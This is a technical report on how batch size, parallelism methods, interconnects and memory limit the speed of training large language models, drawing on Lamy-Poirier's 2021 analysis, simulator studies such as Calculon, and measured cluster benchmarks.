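Later experiments suggest that bigger models tolerate bigger batches mainly because developers train them on more text. For *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with batches from 64 to 16,384 sequences. They set a target loss for each model, tuned the training settings for each batch size and counted the steps needed to reach the target. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs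 at most 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would predict. With the amount of training data fixed, their fit implies that an eight-fold larger model has a critical batch only about 20 percent larger. When data grows along with the model, the same increase in model size multiplies the critical batch by about 2.7.

The critical size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports direct measurements on two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss in 43 percent fewer steps. Lamy-Poirier had anticipated this in 2021. His calculations use the late-training value throughout, but he called this wasteful and suggested enlarging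 the cluster during the run.

Newer optimizers seem to tolerate larger batches than Adam. Most of the evidence concerns Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole rather than number by number. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon kept converging well as batches grew, while AdamW, the common variant of Adam, often stopped benefiting. *Muon* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Muon needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, and that this saving holds or grows beyond the critical batch size. In tests on a 320-million-parameter model, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that a higher momentum setting, which gives past gradients more weight in each update, lowers the critical batch size.

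*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports results for a different new optimizer with 10.4 billion training tokens. Batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens reached final losses within 0.001 of each other, and 2 million tokens was within 0.004. The formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted for Adam gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens for that much data. The newer optimizer seems to allow batches at least twice as large as Adam does, though the comparison is rough because the two studies define the limit differently.

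### Why the batch caps the number of GPUs

Data and pipeline parallelism draw on the same supply of sequences, so even together they can occupy at most 2,415 GPUs with a batch of 2,415 sequences. Tensor parallelism multiplies that number:

```
most GPUs = sequences per batch × GPUs sharing each multiplication
```

With 16 GPUs sharing each multiplication, the limit rises to 2,415 × 16 = 38,640.

The shortest time follows directly. Lamy-Poirier assumed 100,000 steps. At the limit, each GPU does one sixteenth of the work on one sequence in every step. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which includes the recomputation for activation checkpointing, that is

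```
8 × 2,560 × 1.26 trillion / 16 = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per step
```

An A100 running at its peak speed needs 5.2 seconds for this, so 100,000 steps take 6.0 days. The batch size cancels out because a larger batch would occupy more GPUs and leave the time per step unchanged. It would shorten training only if it reduced the number of steps.

### Two methods for using every sequence

Reaching this limit is difficult in practice. If the weights travel over InfiniBand, each group of GPUs must process about five sequences per fetch for the network to keep up, so data parallelism can use only a fifth of the possible groups. Pipeline parallelism can process the five sequences in five different stages at once, but the usual way of running a pipeline loses this benefit, so Lamy-Poirier proposed two changes.

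With ordinary gradient accumulation, a GPU takes one microbatch through all the layers and back before starting the next. Its gradients are complete only during the last microbatch, so it has little time to overlap the all-reduce with other work. If the weights are sharded, it also has to fetch them again for every microbatch. With layered gradient accumulation, the GPU takes all the microbatches through one layer before moving to the next. It fetches each layer's weights once for the whole group, and can send each layer's gradients while it computes the next layer's. With five microbatches of one sequence each, this raises the arithmetic intensity of the weight transfers from 1,280 to 6,400 FLOP per byte, just above the InfiniBand threshold of 5,800. But the GPU has to store the activations of all five microbatches.

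The second change, modular pipeline parallelism, assigns layers to stages in rotation. In an ordinary pipeline with five stages and 160 layers, the first stage holds layers 1 to 32, and the last stage waits until a microbatch has passed through 128 layers. In the modular version, the first stage holds layers 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the last stage waits for only four layers. With five microbatches, the modular version cuts idle time from 80 percent of useful computing time to 2.5 percent. Each microbatch moves between stages after every layer, but this traffic is small enough for InfiniBand.

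Lamy-Poirier tested the combination in 2022, under the name breadth-first pipeline parallelism, by training a 52-billion-parameter model on 64 V100 GPUs. Near the smallest possible batch, it ran 53 percent faster than ordinary pipelines and 43 percent faster than a rival schedule that also rotates the layers. For the rival schedule with eight rotations, the bandwidth formula, which counts only bytes, predicted a network overhead of 1.6 percent. The measured overhead was at least 40 percent, which he attributed mainly to latency and synchronisation. Running the transfers during computation removed most but not all of this overhead, and four rotations worked better than eight. The 2021 design for the trillion-parameter model has 32 rotations, so its calculated efficiency is probably too high.

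### From 630 years to a week

The table gives the fastest configurations that Lamy-Poirier found for the 1.26-trillion-parameter model. The GPU-days are this report's own calculation, the number of GPUs multiplied by the training time. Where the memory needed exceeds the A100's 80 GB, the design moves the excess to the host computer.

| Method | GPUs | Time | GPU-days | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
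| One GPU | 1 | 630 years | 230,000 | 61,000 GB |
| Data parallelism, sharded weights | 483 | 1.3 years | 230,000 | 202 GB |
| Data and ordinary pipeline | 480 | 2.4 years | 420,000 | 255 GB |
| Data and modular pipeline | 2,415 | 100 days | 240,000 | 76 GB |
| Data and 16-way tensor, sharded weights | 7,728 | 32 days | 250,000 | 13 GB |
| Standard 3D parallelism | 35,840 | 13 days | 470,000 | 10 GB |
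| 3D with both new methods | 38,640 | 6.8 days | 260,000 | 4.7 GB |

Adding 16-way tensor parallelism makes training about 15 times as fast, cutting the time from 1.3 years to 32 days when added to data parallelism and from 100 days to 6.8 when added to the modular pipeline. Data parallelism has a far larger effect, cutting the time from 630 years to 1.3, but the batch size stops it from going much further. Tensor parallelism gives the next largest speed-up, which supports the claim that it is the key to faster training. The new pipeline methods also halve the time of standard 3D parallelism.

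Training time falls by a factor of about 34,000 from the top row of the table to the bottom, but GPU-days vary by no more than a factor of two. If cost is proportional to GPU-days, the 630-year run costs no more than any other. With the modular pipeline, adding tensor parallelism makes the run 15 times as fast but uses about 9 percent more GPU-days. The modular pipeline saves money compared with standard 3D parallelism, whose 160-stage pipeline leaves GPUs idle about half the time. The table therefore gives little evidence that fast links reduce the cost of training, and it leaves out the price of the links.

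Lamy-Poirier's slower schedules need less tensor parallelism. Training in about a month takes only four-way tensor parallelism on 7,400 GPUs, and training in six months takes 1,310 GPUs with no tensor parallelism. Both options use about 236,000 GPU-days. A developer who can wait six months therefore doesn't need tensor parallelism for speed.

These times assume that GPUs compute at their peak speed, and Lamy-Poirier notes that they are probably too short. The overhead of tensor parallelism is also about twice what he calculated, because of the mismatched bandwidth units described earlier. Correcting this error raises the time in the last row from 6.8 to about 7.2 days. If the cluster reached only the 41 percent utilization that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, the same run would take about 11 days. These adjustments don't change the order of the rows much.

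### Ethernet between servers

Lamy-Poirier also argued that Ethernet could replace InfiniBand. He assumed a 400 Gb/s Ethernet connection for each 16-GPU server, which leaves 25 Gb/s per GPU, an eighth of the InfiniBand speed. Longer pipelines can make up for the slower network, because the stages then collect more sequences for each exchange of weights. He estimated that the trillion-parameter run would take only about 4 percent longer, and that smaller models would slow down more.

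A rough check with his formulas gives a bigger penalty. With sharded weights, each data-parallel group would need about 37 sequences instead of five to keep the Ethernet link from becoming the bottleneck. Processing all 37 at once takes 37 pipeline stages, and the pipeline's idle time grows from 2.5 percent to about 22 percent. The run would be roughly 14 percent slower, which is still tolerable.

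In this design, Ethernet carries only the weights and the pipeline traffic, while NVLink connects the 16 GPUs that share each multiplication. If those GPUs exchanged activations over the same Ethernet links, they would spend about 15 times as long waiting as computing (a new calculation from the corrected formula). A slow network between servers is therefore compatible with his emphasis on fast interconnects, as long as the links inside each server are fast.

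### Memory in the fastest run

The fastest configuration uses 4.72 GB on each GPU, one seventeenth of an A100's memory. The largest part, 2.75 GB, holds temporary copies of weights and gradients for the layers in use. Saved activations for the backward pass take 1.22 GB, and the activations of the current layer take 0.39 GB. The weights and optimizer state take about 14,000 GB in total, but only 0.36 GB per GPU because they are split across 38,640 GPUs.

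Memory use is low mainly because the cluster is so large. In the six-month schedules, the version without tensor parallelism needs about 84 GB per GPU, slightly more than an A100 has, and it depends on offloading. With 16-way tensor parallelism and 1,360 GPUs, each GPU needs about 15 GB because it works with a sixteenth of every layer. Tensor parallelism is therefore useful for saving memory on small clusters, even when the extra speed isn't needed.

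Lamy-Poirier went further and argued that memory will never be the problem for large models. Suppose that future hardware can train any given model in one month. The required memory then grows roughly with the number of parameters, while the required computing speed grows faster, because larger models in his family also see longer sequences and larger batches. Looking only at the weights and optimizer state, with 12 bytes and 8 FLOP per token for each parameter, the number of parameters cancels:

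```
bytes of memory needed per FLOP/s = 1.5 × training time in seconds / tokens
```

For a month of training on the 618 billion tokens of his example, this is about 6 millionths of a byte per FLOP/s (a new calculation). An A100 has about 256 millionths, roughly 40 times as much. Training on more tokens increases this margin and allowing more time reduces it, which is why fine-tuning on a small cluster can run out of memory when pretraining does not. The margin is smaller on newer chips. An H100 has only about 81 millionths, less than a third of the A100's figure.

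### Redoing the time with more training data

The example run processes 618 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter. Developers now use far more. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a common guide after a 2022 study by Google DeepMind, and Meta used 38 for Llama 3.1 405B. The low ratio in the example also makes the paper's limits on model size look generous. The paper gives a maximum of about 4.5 trillion parameters for one month of training and 50 trillion for one year, but by its own formula the 50-trillion-parameter model would be trained on only 0.04 tokens per parameter.

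At 20 tokens per parameter, the 1.26-trillion-parameter model needs 25 trillion tokens, about 41 times as many as in the table. With the same batch size, every training time in the table grows by that factor. The fastest run takes 277 days instead of 6.8, standard 3D parallelism takes about 1.5 years, and the modular pipeline without tensor parallelism takes 11 years.

However, the batch size should grow with the amount of data, because the critical size does. The next table applies several published formulas to both versions of the run. Schaipp fitted a formula for the best batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, and also lists earlier formulas from Shane Bergsma and colleagues and from DeepSeek. The critical batch size is usually somewhat larger than the best one. The table's results are new calculations that extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

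| Formula | Batch for 0.6 trillion tokens | Batch for 25 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lamy-Poirier (critical, depends on parameters) | 6.2 million | 6.2 million |
| Zhang and colleagues (critical, depends on data) | 6 million | 34 million |
| Schaipp (best) | 3 million | 26 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues (best) | 3 million | 11 million |
| DeepSeek (best) | 11 million | 143 million |

For the original short run, the 2021 batch size is well within the range of the later estimates, even though it came from a rough assumption about GPT-3. For the longer run, every formula gives a larger batch size, but the largest result is 13 times the smallest.

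With the 34-million-token batch, the fastest run takes about 51 days and needs about 210,000 A100s. Without tensor parallelism, about 13,000 A100s would take two years. Both runs use close to 10 or 11 million GPU-days. Tensor parallelism is therefore still essential for training such a dense model quickly on 2021 hardware, but the full speed-up requires an enormous cluster.

Faster chips weaken the case for tensor parallelism. A GB300 does about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an A100, so a 13,000-GPU cluster of GB300s would need roughly three months at peak speed without tensor parallelism. Newer optimizers that allow larger batches would shorten this further.

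The critical batch limits training time less for a mixture-of-experts model, because the time per sequence depends only on the active parameters. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 27 million tokens, or 6,600 sequences of 4,096 tokens. With one sequence on each GPU, 6,600 GB300s at 40 percent utilization would finish in about eight days without tensor parallelism. This lower limit is rough because the formula comes from dense models trained with Adam, and in a mixture-of-experts model each expert sees only part of every batch (on average one token in 32 in DeepSeek-V3). Even if the true limit were several times higher, the critical batch would not keep such a run from finishing in a reasonable time.

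The 2018 equation can also exaggerate the advantage of small batches. By that equation, no batch size uses tokens more efficiently than the smallest possible one, and Lamy-Poirier counted his methods' ability to train with only 102 sequences per batch in the six-month schedule as an extra gain. Schaipp points out that this contradicts experience with AdamW, for which the best batch size grows with the token budget. Batch sizes within about a four-fold range waste at most 5 percent of the compute, but 102 sequences is about 12 times smaller than the best batch in Schaipp's formula. Tensor parallelism can save tokens by keeping the batch from growing too large, but with AdamW, shrinking it this far gains nothing.

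### How many chips for memory, and how many for speed

Xu and colleagues calculated that holding Llama 3.1 405B takes at least 102 H100s, if 80 percent of their memory is usable, and that training it in 60 days takes at least 18,478. Meta spread one copy of the model across 128 GPUs.

A mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion of them active, has an even narrower gap than the roughly ten-fold one for DeepSeek-V3, under the same assumptions and with the same 15.6 trillion tokens. The Llama figures below come from Xu and colleagues, and the others are new calculations.

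| Accelerator | Memory | Llama 3.1 405B: to hold / to train in 60 days | Mixture of experts: to hold / to train in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 102 / 18,478 | 400 / 2,240 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 45 / 8,125 | 178 / 980 |
| Google TPU v6e | 34 GB | 236 / 19,915 | 930 / 2,410 |

On H100s, speed requires about 180 times as many chips as memory for Llama, but only 5.6 times as many for the mixture-of-experts model. Dividing one bound by the other shows where the difference comes from:

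```
chips for speed / chips for memory
  = 0.75 × (active / total parameters) × (memory / peak FLOP/s per chip) × (tokens / seconds of training)
```

Only about 3 percent of the mixture-of-experts model's parameters are active, which explains the whole change. A longer schedule narrows the gap further. With about 11 months instead of 60 days, both bounds on cluster size would be 400 H100s, and for any longer schedule memory would set the minimum.

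The memory bound leaves out activations, communication buffers and extra copies of weights stored on more than one GPU, so the real margin is smaller than 5.6, and in some simulations memory capacity does limit training. The calculation still supports Lamy-Poirier's view for a large developer that wants to train quickly, but it gives less support to his idea that GPUs need only a small amount of fast memory. The TPU v6e computes about as fast as an H100 but has less than half the memory, and its margin for the mixture-of-experts model falls to 2.6. A chip of the same speed with about 13 GB would have no margin.

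## Simulations: which hardware parameter changes training speed most

Lamy-Poirier compared a few configurations by formula. A real cluster allows many thousands of combinations of data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, and changing one piece of hardware can change which is fastest. Researchers therefore write simulators that predict how long a training step will take with any combination, and use them to search for the fastest, even on hardware that nobody has built yet.

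### How an analytical simulator works

*Calculon* (Isaev, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open-source simulator on which several later studies build. The simulator predicts time and memory use from descriptions of the model, the way the software divides and schedules the work, and the hardware, including two levels of memory and more than one network. Researchers call it analytical because it calculates everything from formulas, without running any part of the model or replaying a recording of a real run.

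Subramanian, Rrapaj and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models*, took the same approach at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and set out the steps. For every operation in a layer, their program counts the FLOP, the bytes that the GPU reads from and writes to HBM, and the bytes that cross the links. All three depend on how the configuration splits the matrices. The program then turns the counts into a time:

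```
time of an operation = max( FLOP / peak FLOP/s , HBM bytes / HBM bandwidth )
                       + transfer time that computing cannot hide
```

The simulation adds up the time taken by the operations and layers and the idle time of the pipeline, rejects any configuration that does not fit in HBM, and keeps the fastest of the rest.

The layers of a language model repeat the same computation, so Calculon does not have to work through each one separately, and an estimate takes about a millisecond. At that rate, a billion configurations take about 12 days on one processor core, or an hour on 300 cores.

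*Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) reports that Calculon's predictions for four dense models, with 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters, came within 10 percent of the measured speed on Selene, a supercomputer with A100s. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Calculon on a much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, running on Ascend accelerators. Across six configurations, Calculon's predicted step time was off by about 9 percent on average. It ranked the six almost correctly and identified the fastest.

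Calculon predicted total time more accurately than the times for individual matrix multiplications, which were off by 43 percent, so some of the errors probably cancelled out. It also wrongly rejected 7 of 20 configurations that did fit in memory. In several configurations that stored activations instead of recomputing them, it overestimated memory use by 13 to 29 GiB per device (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB). Its ranking of configurations by speed is therefore more reliable than its predictions of which ones fit.

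### The 2023 finding that memory is the usual bottleneck

In *Scaling Infrastructure to Support Multi-Trillion Parameter LLM Training* (2023), Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc used Calculon to study dense models of 1 trillion to 128 trillion parameters. They noted that utilization can be 50 percent or less in practice, and looked for systems that could reach 75 percent. They varied each GPU's HBM from 40 to 160 GiB and added up to 2,048 GiB of slower memory for offloading. With offloading, HBM holds only the few layers in use. While the GPU computes one layer, it fetches the next layer's data and sends back the previous one's. The transfers add no time if they finish before the computation does.

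Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc concluded that memory is usually the bottleneck for large models, which contradicts Lamy-Poirier. To train an 11-trillion-parameter model at the target utilization, a cluster of 4,096 H100s with the standard 80 GiB of HBM needed 512 GiB of slower offloading memory per GPU. A 128-trillion-parameter model needed 120 GiB of HBM and 2,048 GiB of offloading memory per GPU. The offloading memory needed only about 100 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction. Beyond 10 trillion parameters, HBM capacity had to grow with the model even with offloading. Clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs training such models also needed scale-up domains larger than the eight GPUs that the study assumed.

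A 1-trillion-parameter model ran into a different limit. Isaev simulated clusters of up to 16,384 GPUs, and this model's training speed stopped improving near 12,288. By that point, each GPU's multiplications are small and inefficient, and they finish too quickly to hide the communication. Isaev and colleagues also name the two limits that Lamy-Poirier worked with, the batch size for data parallelism and the size of the fast domain for tensor parallelism. The simulations therefore point to the same cause as Lamy-Poirier's work on a model of about this size, which is the difficulty of dividing the work and not a shortage of memory. However, he expected a similar model to keep 38,640 GPUs busy. His calculations assume peak speed, whereas Calculon lowers the speed of small multiplications, which probably explains much of the difference.

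The studies disagree about memory largely because they treated cluster size differently. Lamy-Poirier let the cluster grow until the batch size limited it, whereas Isaev and colleagues kept 4,096 GPUs and let the model grow. Isaev and colleagues also counted 20 bytes per parameter, compared with Lamy-Poirier's 12. On their cluster, weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 54 GB per GPU for 11 trillion parameters and 625 GB for 128 trillion (new calculations).

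A cluster that small would take far too long to train such models. At 75 percent utilization, 4,096 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the dense 11-trillion-parameter model would take about 150 years to train, and the 128-trillion-parameter model about 20,000 years. Even with only the 618 billion tokens of Lamy-Poirier's example, the smaller model would take five months and the larger one five years. Training them in a practical amount of time would require many more GPUs, each holding a proportionally smaller share of the model.

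That reply works less well for mixture-of-experts models. If only 3 percent of the 11 trillion parameters were active, the same cluster could train the model on 15.6 trillion tokens in about four months (this report's calculation, assuming the same utilization). The model would still need its full 220 TB of memory. Isaev and colleagues did not simulate this case, and *MLSYSIM* (2026) notes that Calculon does not support mixture-of-experts models.

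The utilization target also raises the demand for memory. Utilization doesn't count the arithmetic of recomputing activations, so with the full recomputation that Lamy-Poirier assumed, even a GPU that was never idle could not exceed 6/8, or 75 percent. A target of 75 percent therefore requires storing most of the activations, in HBM or slower memory. Dong and colleagues found the overestimates in configurations that store activations, so Calculon may also have overestimated the bottleneck, although their test is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

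### The size of the fast domain

Subramanian and colleagues simulated a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and a layer width of 25,600, the same width as in Lamy-Poirier's example. They compared A100, H200 and B200 GPUs in scale-up domains of 4, 8 and 64, with batches of 4,096 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. Training on 1 trillion tokens took roughly 30 days on about 16,000 A100s and 3 to 5 days on the same number of B200s.

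One set of simulations used 16,384 B200s in domains of eight, fixed the pipeline at 64 stages, and varied tensor and data parallelism. Eight-way tensor parallelism gave the fastest step. With more tensor parallelism, the GPUs spent more time exchanging activations, while using less of it moved GPUs to data parallelism, which left fewer microbatches per group and more idle time in the pipeline. The best configuration used about 40 GB of HBM per GPU, less than a quarter of what a B200 has, which agrees with Lamy-Poirier's view that large clusters need little memory per device.

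With a domain of 64 GPUs, tensor parallelism stayed at eight, but the best pipeline shrank from 64 stages to two, and the extra places in the domain went to data parallelism. The gain comes from faster data-parallel communication, which makes long pipelines, with their idle time, unnecessary. A data-parallel group with many members in one domain can send gradients and weights through all their network cards at once, until NVLink becomes the limit. At the GB300's speeds, nine cards of 100 GB/s match the NVLink bandwidth of one GPU.

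Training without a pipeline would have been faster still, but the model did not fit in a B200's memory that way. Memory capacity therefore matters somewhat again once fast links remove the other reasons for splitting the model. Larger domains helped this model mainly above 10,000 GPUs and on the smallest clusters, where the model fits only with a lot of tensor parallelism. In between, the effect was mild, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may gain little from large domains.

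They also tested two-dimensional tensor parallelism. In the ordinary one-dimensional form, every GPU in the group exchanges activations for all the tokens, however many GPUs there are. The two-dimensional form arranges the GPUs in a grid of *n*₁ × *n*₂, splits the weights along one side and the tokens of each sequence along the other. Counted in units of one full activation tensor, the forward traffic per layer is:

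```
one-dimensional:   4
two-dimensional:   4/n₂ + 2/n₁
```

The 2/*n*₁ term comes from two additional exchanges inside the attention block. For 32 GPUs in an 8 × 4 grid, the two-dimensional form sends 1.25 units where the one-dimensional form sends 4 (calculated for this report), but *n*₂ GPUs hold copies of the same weights and must combine their gradients. A variant called SUMMA avoids the copies by also sending pieces of the weights, which increases traffic. One-dimensional tensor parallelism performed well for the trillion-parameter model, but both two-dimensional forms shortened training further. SUMMA helped most on small clusters, small domains and GPUs with little memory.

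Long sequences changed these results. For a scientific image model with 64,800 tokens per sequence, activations filled so much memory that one-dimensional tensor parallelism could not run. Domain size and HBM capacity affected training speed at every cluster size. The same may be true of language models with very long sequences, though developers usually reserve such lengths for fine-tuning.

The program's predictions for a 175-billion-parameter model on 512 A100s were off by 4 to 15 percent. It doesn't model offloading, pipelines that rotate the layers or most ways of hiding the delay from tensor-parallel traffic, so it may underestimate how fast good software can train a model on a slower network.

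### The 2025 Intel study

Tithi and colleagues, most of whom work at Intel, added support for mixture-of-experts layers to Calculon. They checked the extended program against Mistral models on 64 H100s and report errors below 10 percent, but left the details to a separate paper. They then searched for the best configuration for three models: the dense 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a 1.8-trillion-parameter model with 16 experts based on unofficial estimates of GPT-4, and a hypothetical 29-trillion-parameter model with 128 experts. Both mixture-of-experts models use two experts per token.

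The simulated GPUs are faster than any on sale at the time of the study, with 9,200 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 432 GB of HBM each. Most of the simulations compare domains of 64 or 128 of these GPUs and change one hardware parameter at a time, repeating the search after each change.

For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and a domain of 128 accelerators, doubling the scale-up bandwidth from 450 to 900 GB/s made training 1.6 times as fast. In a domain of 64, training became 1.4 times as fast, because some of the expert traffic had to use the slower scale-out network. Increasing the bandwidth eight-fold, to 3,600 GB/s, made training 2.62 times as fast in the larger domain, so the second and third doublings each added about 28 percent. By the cost identity, the first doubling saves money if it raises the price of an accelerator-day by less than 60 percent, and each later doubling saves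 money if it raises the price by less than about 28 percent.

The next table shows the average gain per doubling, calculated here from the reported gains for eight-fold or sixteen-fold increases. Tithi and colleagues simulated the two chip parameters on a network with equal bandwidth everywhere and the two link parameters on an ordinary two-level network.

| Parameter doubled | 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts | 29 trillion parameters, 128 experts | Dense, 175 billion parameters |
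|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 43% | 34% | 27% |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 38% | 24% | 17% |
| Peak FLOP/s | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 11% | 11% | 4% |

The dense model gains most from faster arithmetic, while the mixture-of-experts models gain most from faster memory and links. Tithi and colleagues instead rank arithmetic speed and scale-up bandwidth about equal, with HBM bandwidth behind them.

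These percentages depend heavily on the starting values. The HBM simulations begin at 3 TB/s, or about 3,070 FLOP per byte on the study's GPU. A GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic has a threshold of about 625, so the simulated chip starts with about a fifth as much memory bandwidth relative to its compute. The link simulations begin at about 20,400 FLOP per byte, nearly four times the GB300's figure for NVLink. Doubling NVLink bandwidth on GB300s should therefore speed up training by a factor of less than 1.6.

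On 8,192 GPUs, enlarging the domain made little difference until it could hold all the GPUs that share a layer's experts. Then speed rose sharply, and the traffic left on the scale-out network took less than 1 percent of the time. With a scale-out network of 100 GB/s, the 1.8-trillion-parameter model reached this point with a domain of 64 GPUs and the 29-trillion-parameter model with one of 512. Most of the benefit here comes from expert parallelism, whereas Lamy-Poirier wanted fast links for tensor parallelism in wide dense layers.

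HBM capacity also had a large effect. On 512 GPUs, raising it from 80 GB per GPU to as much as the model could use made training of the 1.8-trillion-parameter model 4.9 times as fast according to the study's text, or 3.75 times according to its summary table. Most of the gain came below 320 GB. With 80 GB, the configuration found by the search used 16-way tensor parallelism just to fit the model, and tensor and expert traffic took 79 percent of the time. With 640 GB, that share fell to 1.6 percent.

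In the 80 GB case, the cluster is close to the smallest that can hold the model. By the study's count, weights, gradients and optimizer state fill 461 of the 512 GPUs, which leaves little memory for activations. The cluster is still large enough to be realistic, since at half their peak speed these GPUs would train the model on 13 trillion tokens in about three months (calculated for this report). Lamy-Poirier's argument about capacity is weakest in a case like this, with few active parameters and very fast chips.

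Tithi and colleagues argue for a flat optical network, with 1,600 GB/s between any two GPUs in the cluster. In their simulations, training was 30 to 60 percent faster on this network than on a two-level network with 200 GB/s between domains. Speed also depended less on the choice of configuration. The best 5,000 configurations differed in speed by only 5 percent on the flat network, compared with as much as 80 percent on two-level ones. They also claim that the flat network would lower the total cost of owning a data centre, giving the saving as 20 to 30 percent in one passage and up to 20 percent or more in another. They did not model cost in detail, so the simulations support only the claim about speed.

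Software affected training speed about as much as some of the hardware did. When communication and computation did not overlap, the mixture-of-experts models ran up to 15 percent slower on the two-level network. The dense model ran up to 43 percent slower, because at 16,384 GPUs each GPU had little computation to do.

### Waiting for the slowest GPU

Most simulators assume that all GPUs in a group reach a collective at the same moment. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (Man, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out a related weakness in formula-based tools such as Calculon, which capture the dependencies between computing and communication poorly.

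Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, measured how long GPUs actually wait for each other. They recorded about 300,000 collectives while fine-tuning four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on groups of four to eight A100s, H100s or H200s. The GPUs' clocks are not comparable, so they compared how long each GPU spent in a collective instead. A collective ends at nearly the same time on every GPU, because none can finish before the last one has contributed its data, so a GPU that spends longer in the collective must have arrived earlier.

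Although the GPUs do identical work under tensor parallelism, they reached communication steps hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In a domain of eight GPUs, waiting took up to nearly 40 percent of tensor-parallel communication time. Devraj and colleagues call this the synchronization tax. Extra bandwidth cannot reduce it, because no data is moving while the GPUs wait.

To find the cause of the delay, the researchers traced each GPU's operations backward from a collective to the previous one that all the GPUs had shared, always following the operation that finished last. They then compared the slowest GPU's chain with the fastest one's to see which operation caused the delay. The method found delays of known length that they had inserted as a test. Variation in matrix multiplication times accounted for 78 percent of the difference between the chains, and attention operations for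 another 15 percent.

The slowest GPU changed from one collective to the next, so replacing a faulty device would not help. Part of the variation came from each GPU adjusting its own clock speed. Locking the clocks reduced the waiting but did not remove it, and it slowed training by up to 14 percent.

The expected wait depends on the slowest of *n* GPUs, so it grows with the size of the group. Devraj and colleagues modelled it with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima:

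```
expected wait = b · ( μ + σ · (0.577 + ln(n/m)) )
```

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the computing time between collectives, *m* is the number of GPUs in the measured groups (four), and μ and σ are constants fitted to the measurements. Each doubling of the domain adds the same amount of waiting. The fitted distribution is a cautious choice, because another matched the data better and would make the wait grow faster. A model fitted on four GPUs predicted the variation in computing time across a 128-GPU job reasonably well.

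Devraj and colleagues then added the wait to ASTRA-sim, a widely used simulator, and extrapolated to 72 GPUs. With communication limited to 12 percent of each step, the corrected simulator gives a required bandwidth 3.3 times as high. As an illustration, if computing takes 880 ms, the limit leaves 120 ms for communication. If the GPUs spend 84 ms of that waiting, the data has to move in 36 ms instead of the full 120 ms, which takes 3.3 times the bandwidth.

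The factor depends heavily on the chosen limit. A related simulation divided a switch of fixed capacity among the GPUs. The switch needed 1.6 times the capacity to meet a 20 percent limit, 5.6 times for 12 percent and 10 times for 11 percent. No amount of bandwidth is enough to meet still tighter limits.

The same simulation favours smaller domains. With a total switch capacity of 518 TB/s, the optimum is 96 GPUs under the usual model and 56 under the corrected one, which gives each GPU about 1.7 times the bandwidth. Communication time changes little near the optimum, so a somewhat larger domain would be only slightly slower. With 16-way tensor parallelism, both models gave the same optimum at the two lower capacities tested. The result is also relevant to proposals to replace large GPUs with many small ones, because each GPU added to a group raises the expected wait for the slowest.

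The evidence for 72 GPUs is a simulation of one 70-billion-parameter model with four-way tensor parallelism, based on measurements of at most eight GPUs in a domain. A pretraining run of a trillion-parameter model might show more or less variation, but some omissions make the estimate too low. Under expert parallelism, GPUs also receive unequal amounts of work. In the one mixture-of-experts model that Devraj and colleagues measured, the typical GPU spent over 60 percent of its expert-parallel communication time waiting. The measured links delivered only 64 percent of their rated bandwidth, while Tithi and colleagues assumed 80 percent. Both differences suggest that the Intel study understates communication time and that some of the gain it attributes to faster links would be lost to waiting.

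## Benchmarks: measured training speed on GPU clusters

A timed run on a real cluster includes the waiting time, software overhead and imperfect links that formulas and simulators have to estimate or leave out. Most of these tests last a few training steps or a few minutes, so they measure speed, not the quality of a finished model.

### Tensor parallelism inside an eight-GPU server

In April 2021, two months before Lamy-Poirier's paper, Narayanan and colleagues published speed tests of dense models with 1.7 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used Selene, whose servers each hold eight A100s. NVLink connects the GPUs within a server, and InfiniBand connects the servers. The largest model had 128 layers, each 25,600 wide, and ran on 3,072 GPUs:

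```
8 (tensor) × 64 (pipeline) × 6 (data) = 3,072 GPUs
```

Each GPU sustained 163 TFLOP/s, or 52 percent of its peak. At that speed, training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. Each batch contained 6.3 million tokens, almost exactly the critical batch size that Lamy-Poirier later estimated for a slightly larger model.

The 52 percent figure overstates useful work because it includes the forward pass that activation checkpointing repeats. The model's own arithmetic took up about 39 percent of peak (calculated for this report), close to Meta's 41 percent for Llama 3.1 405B.

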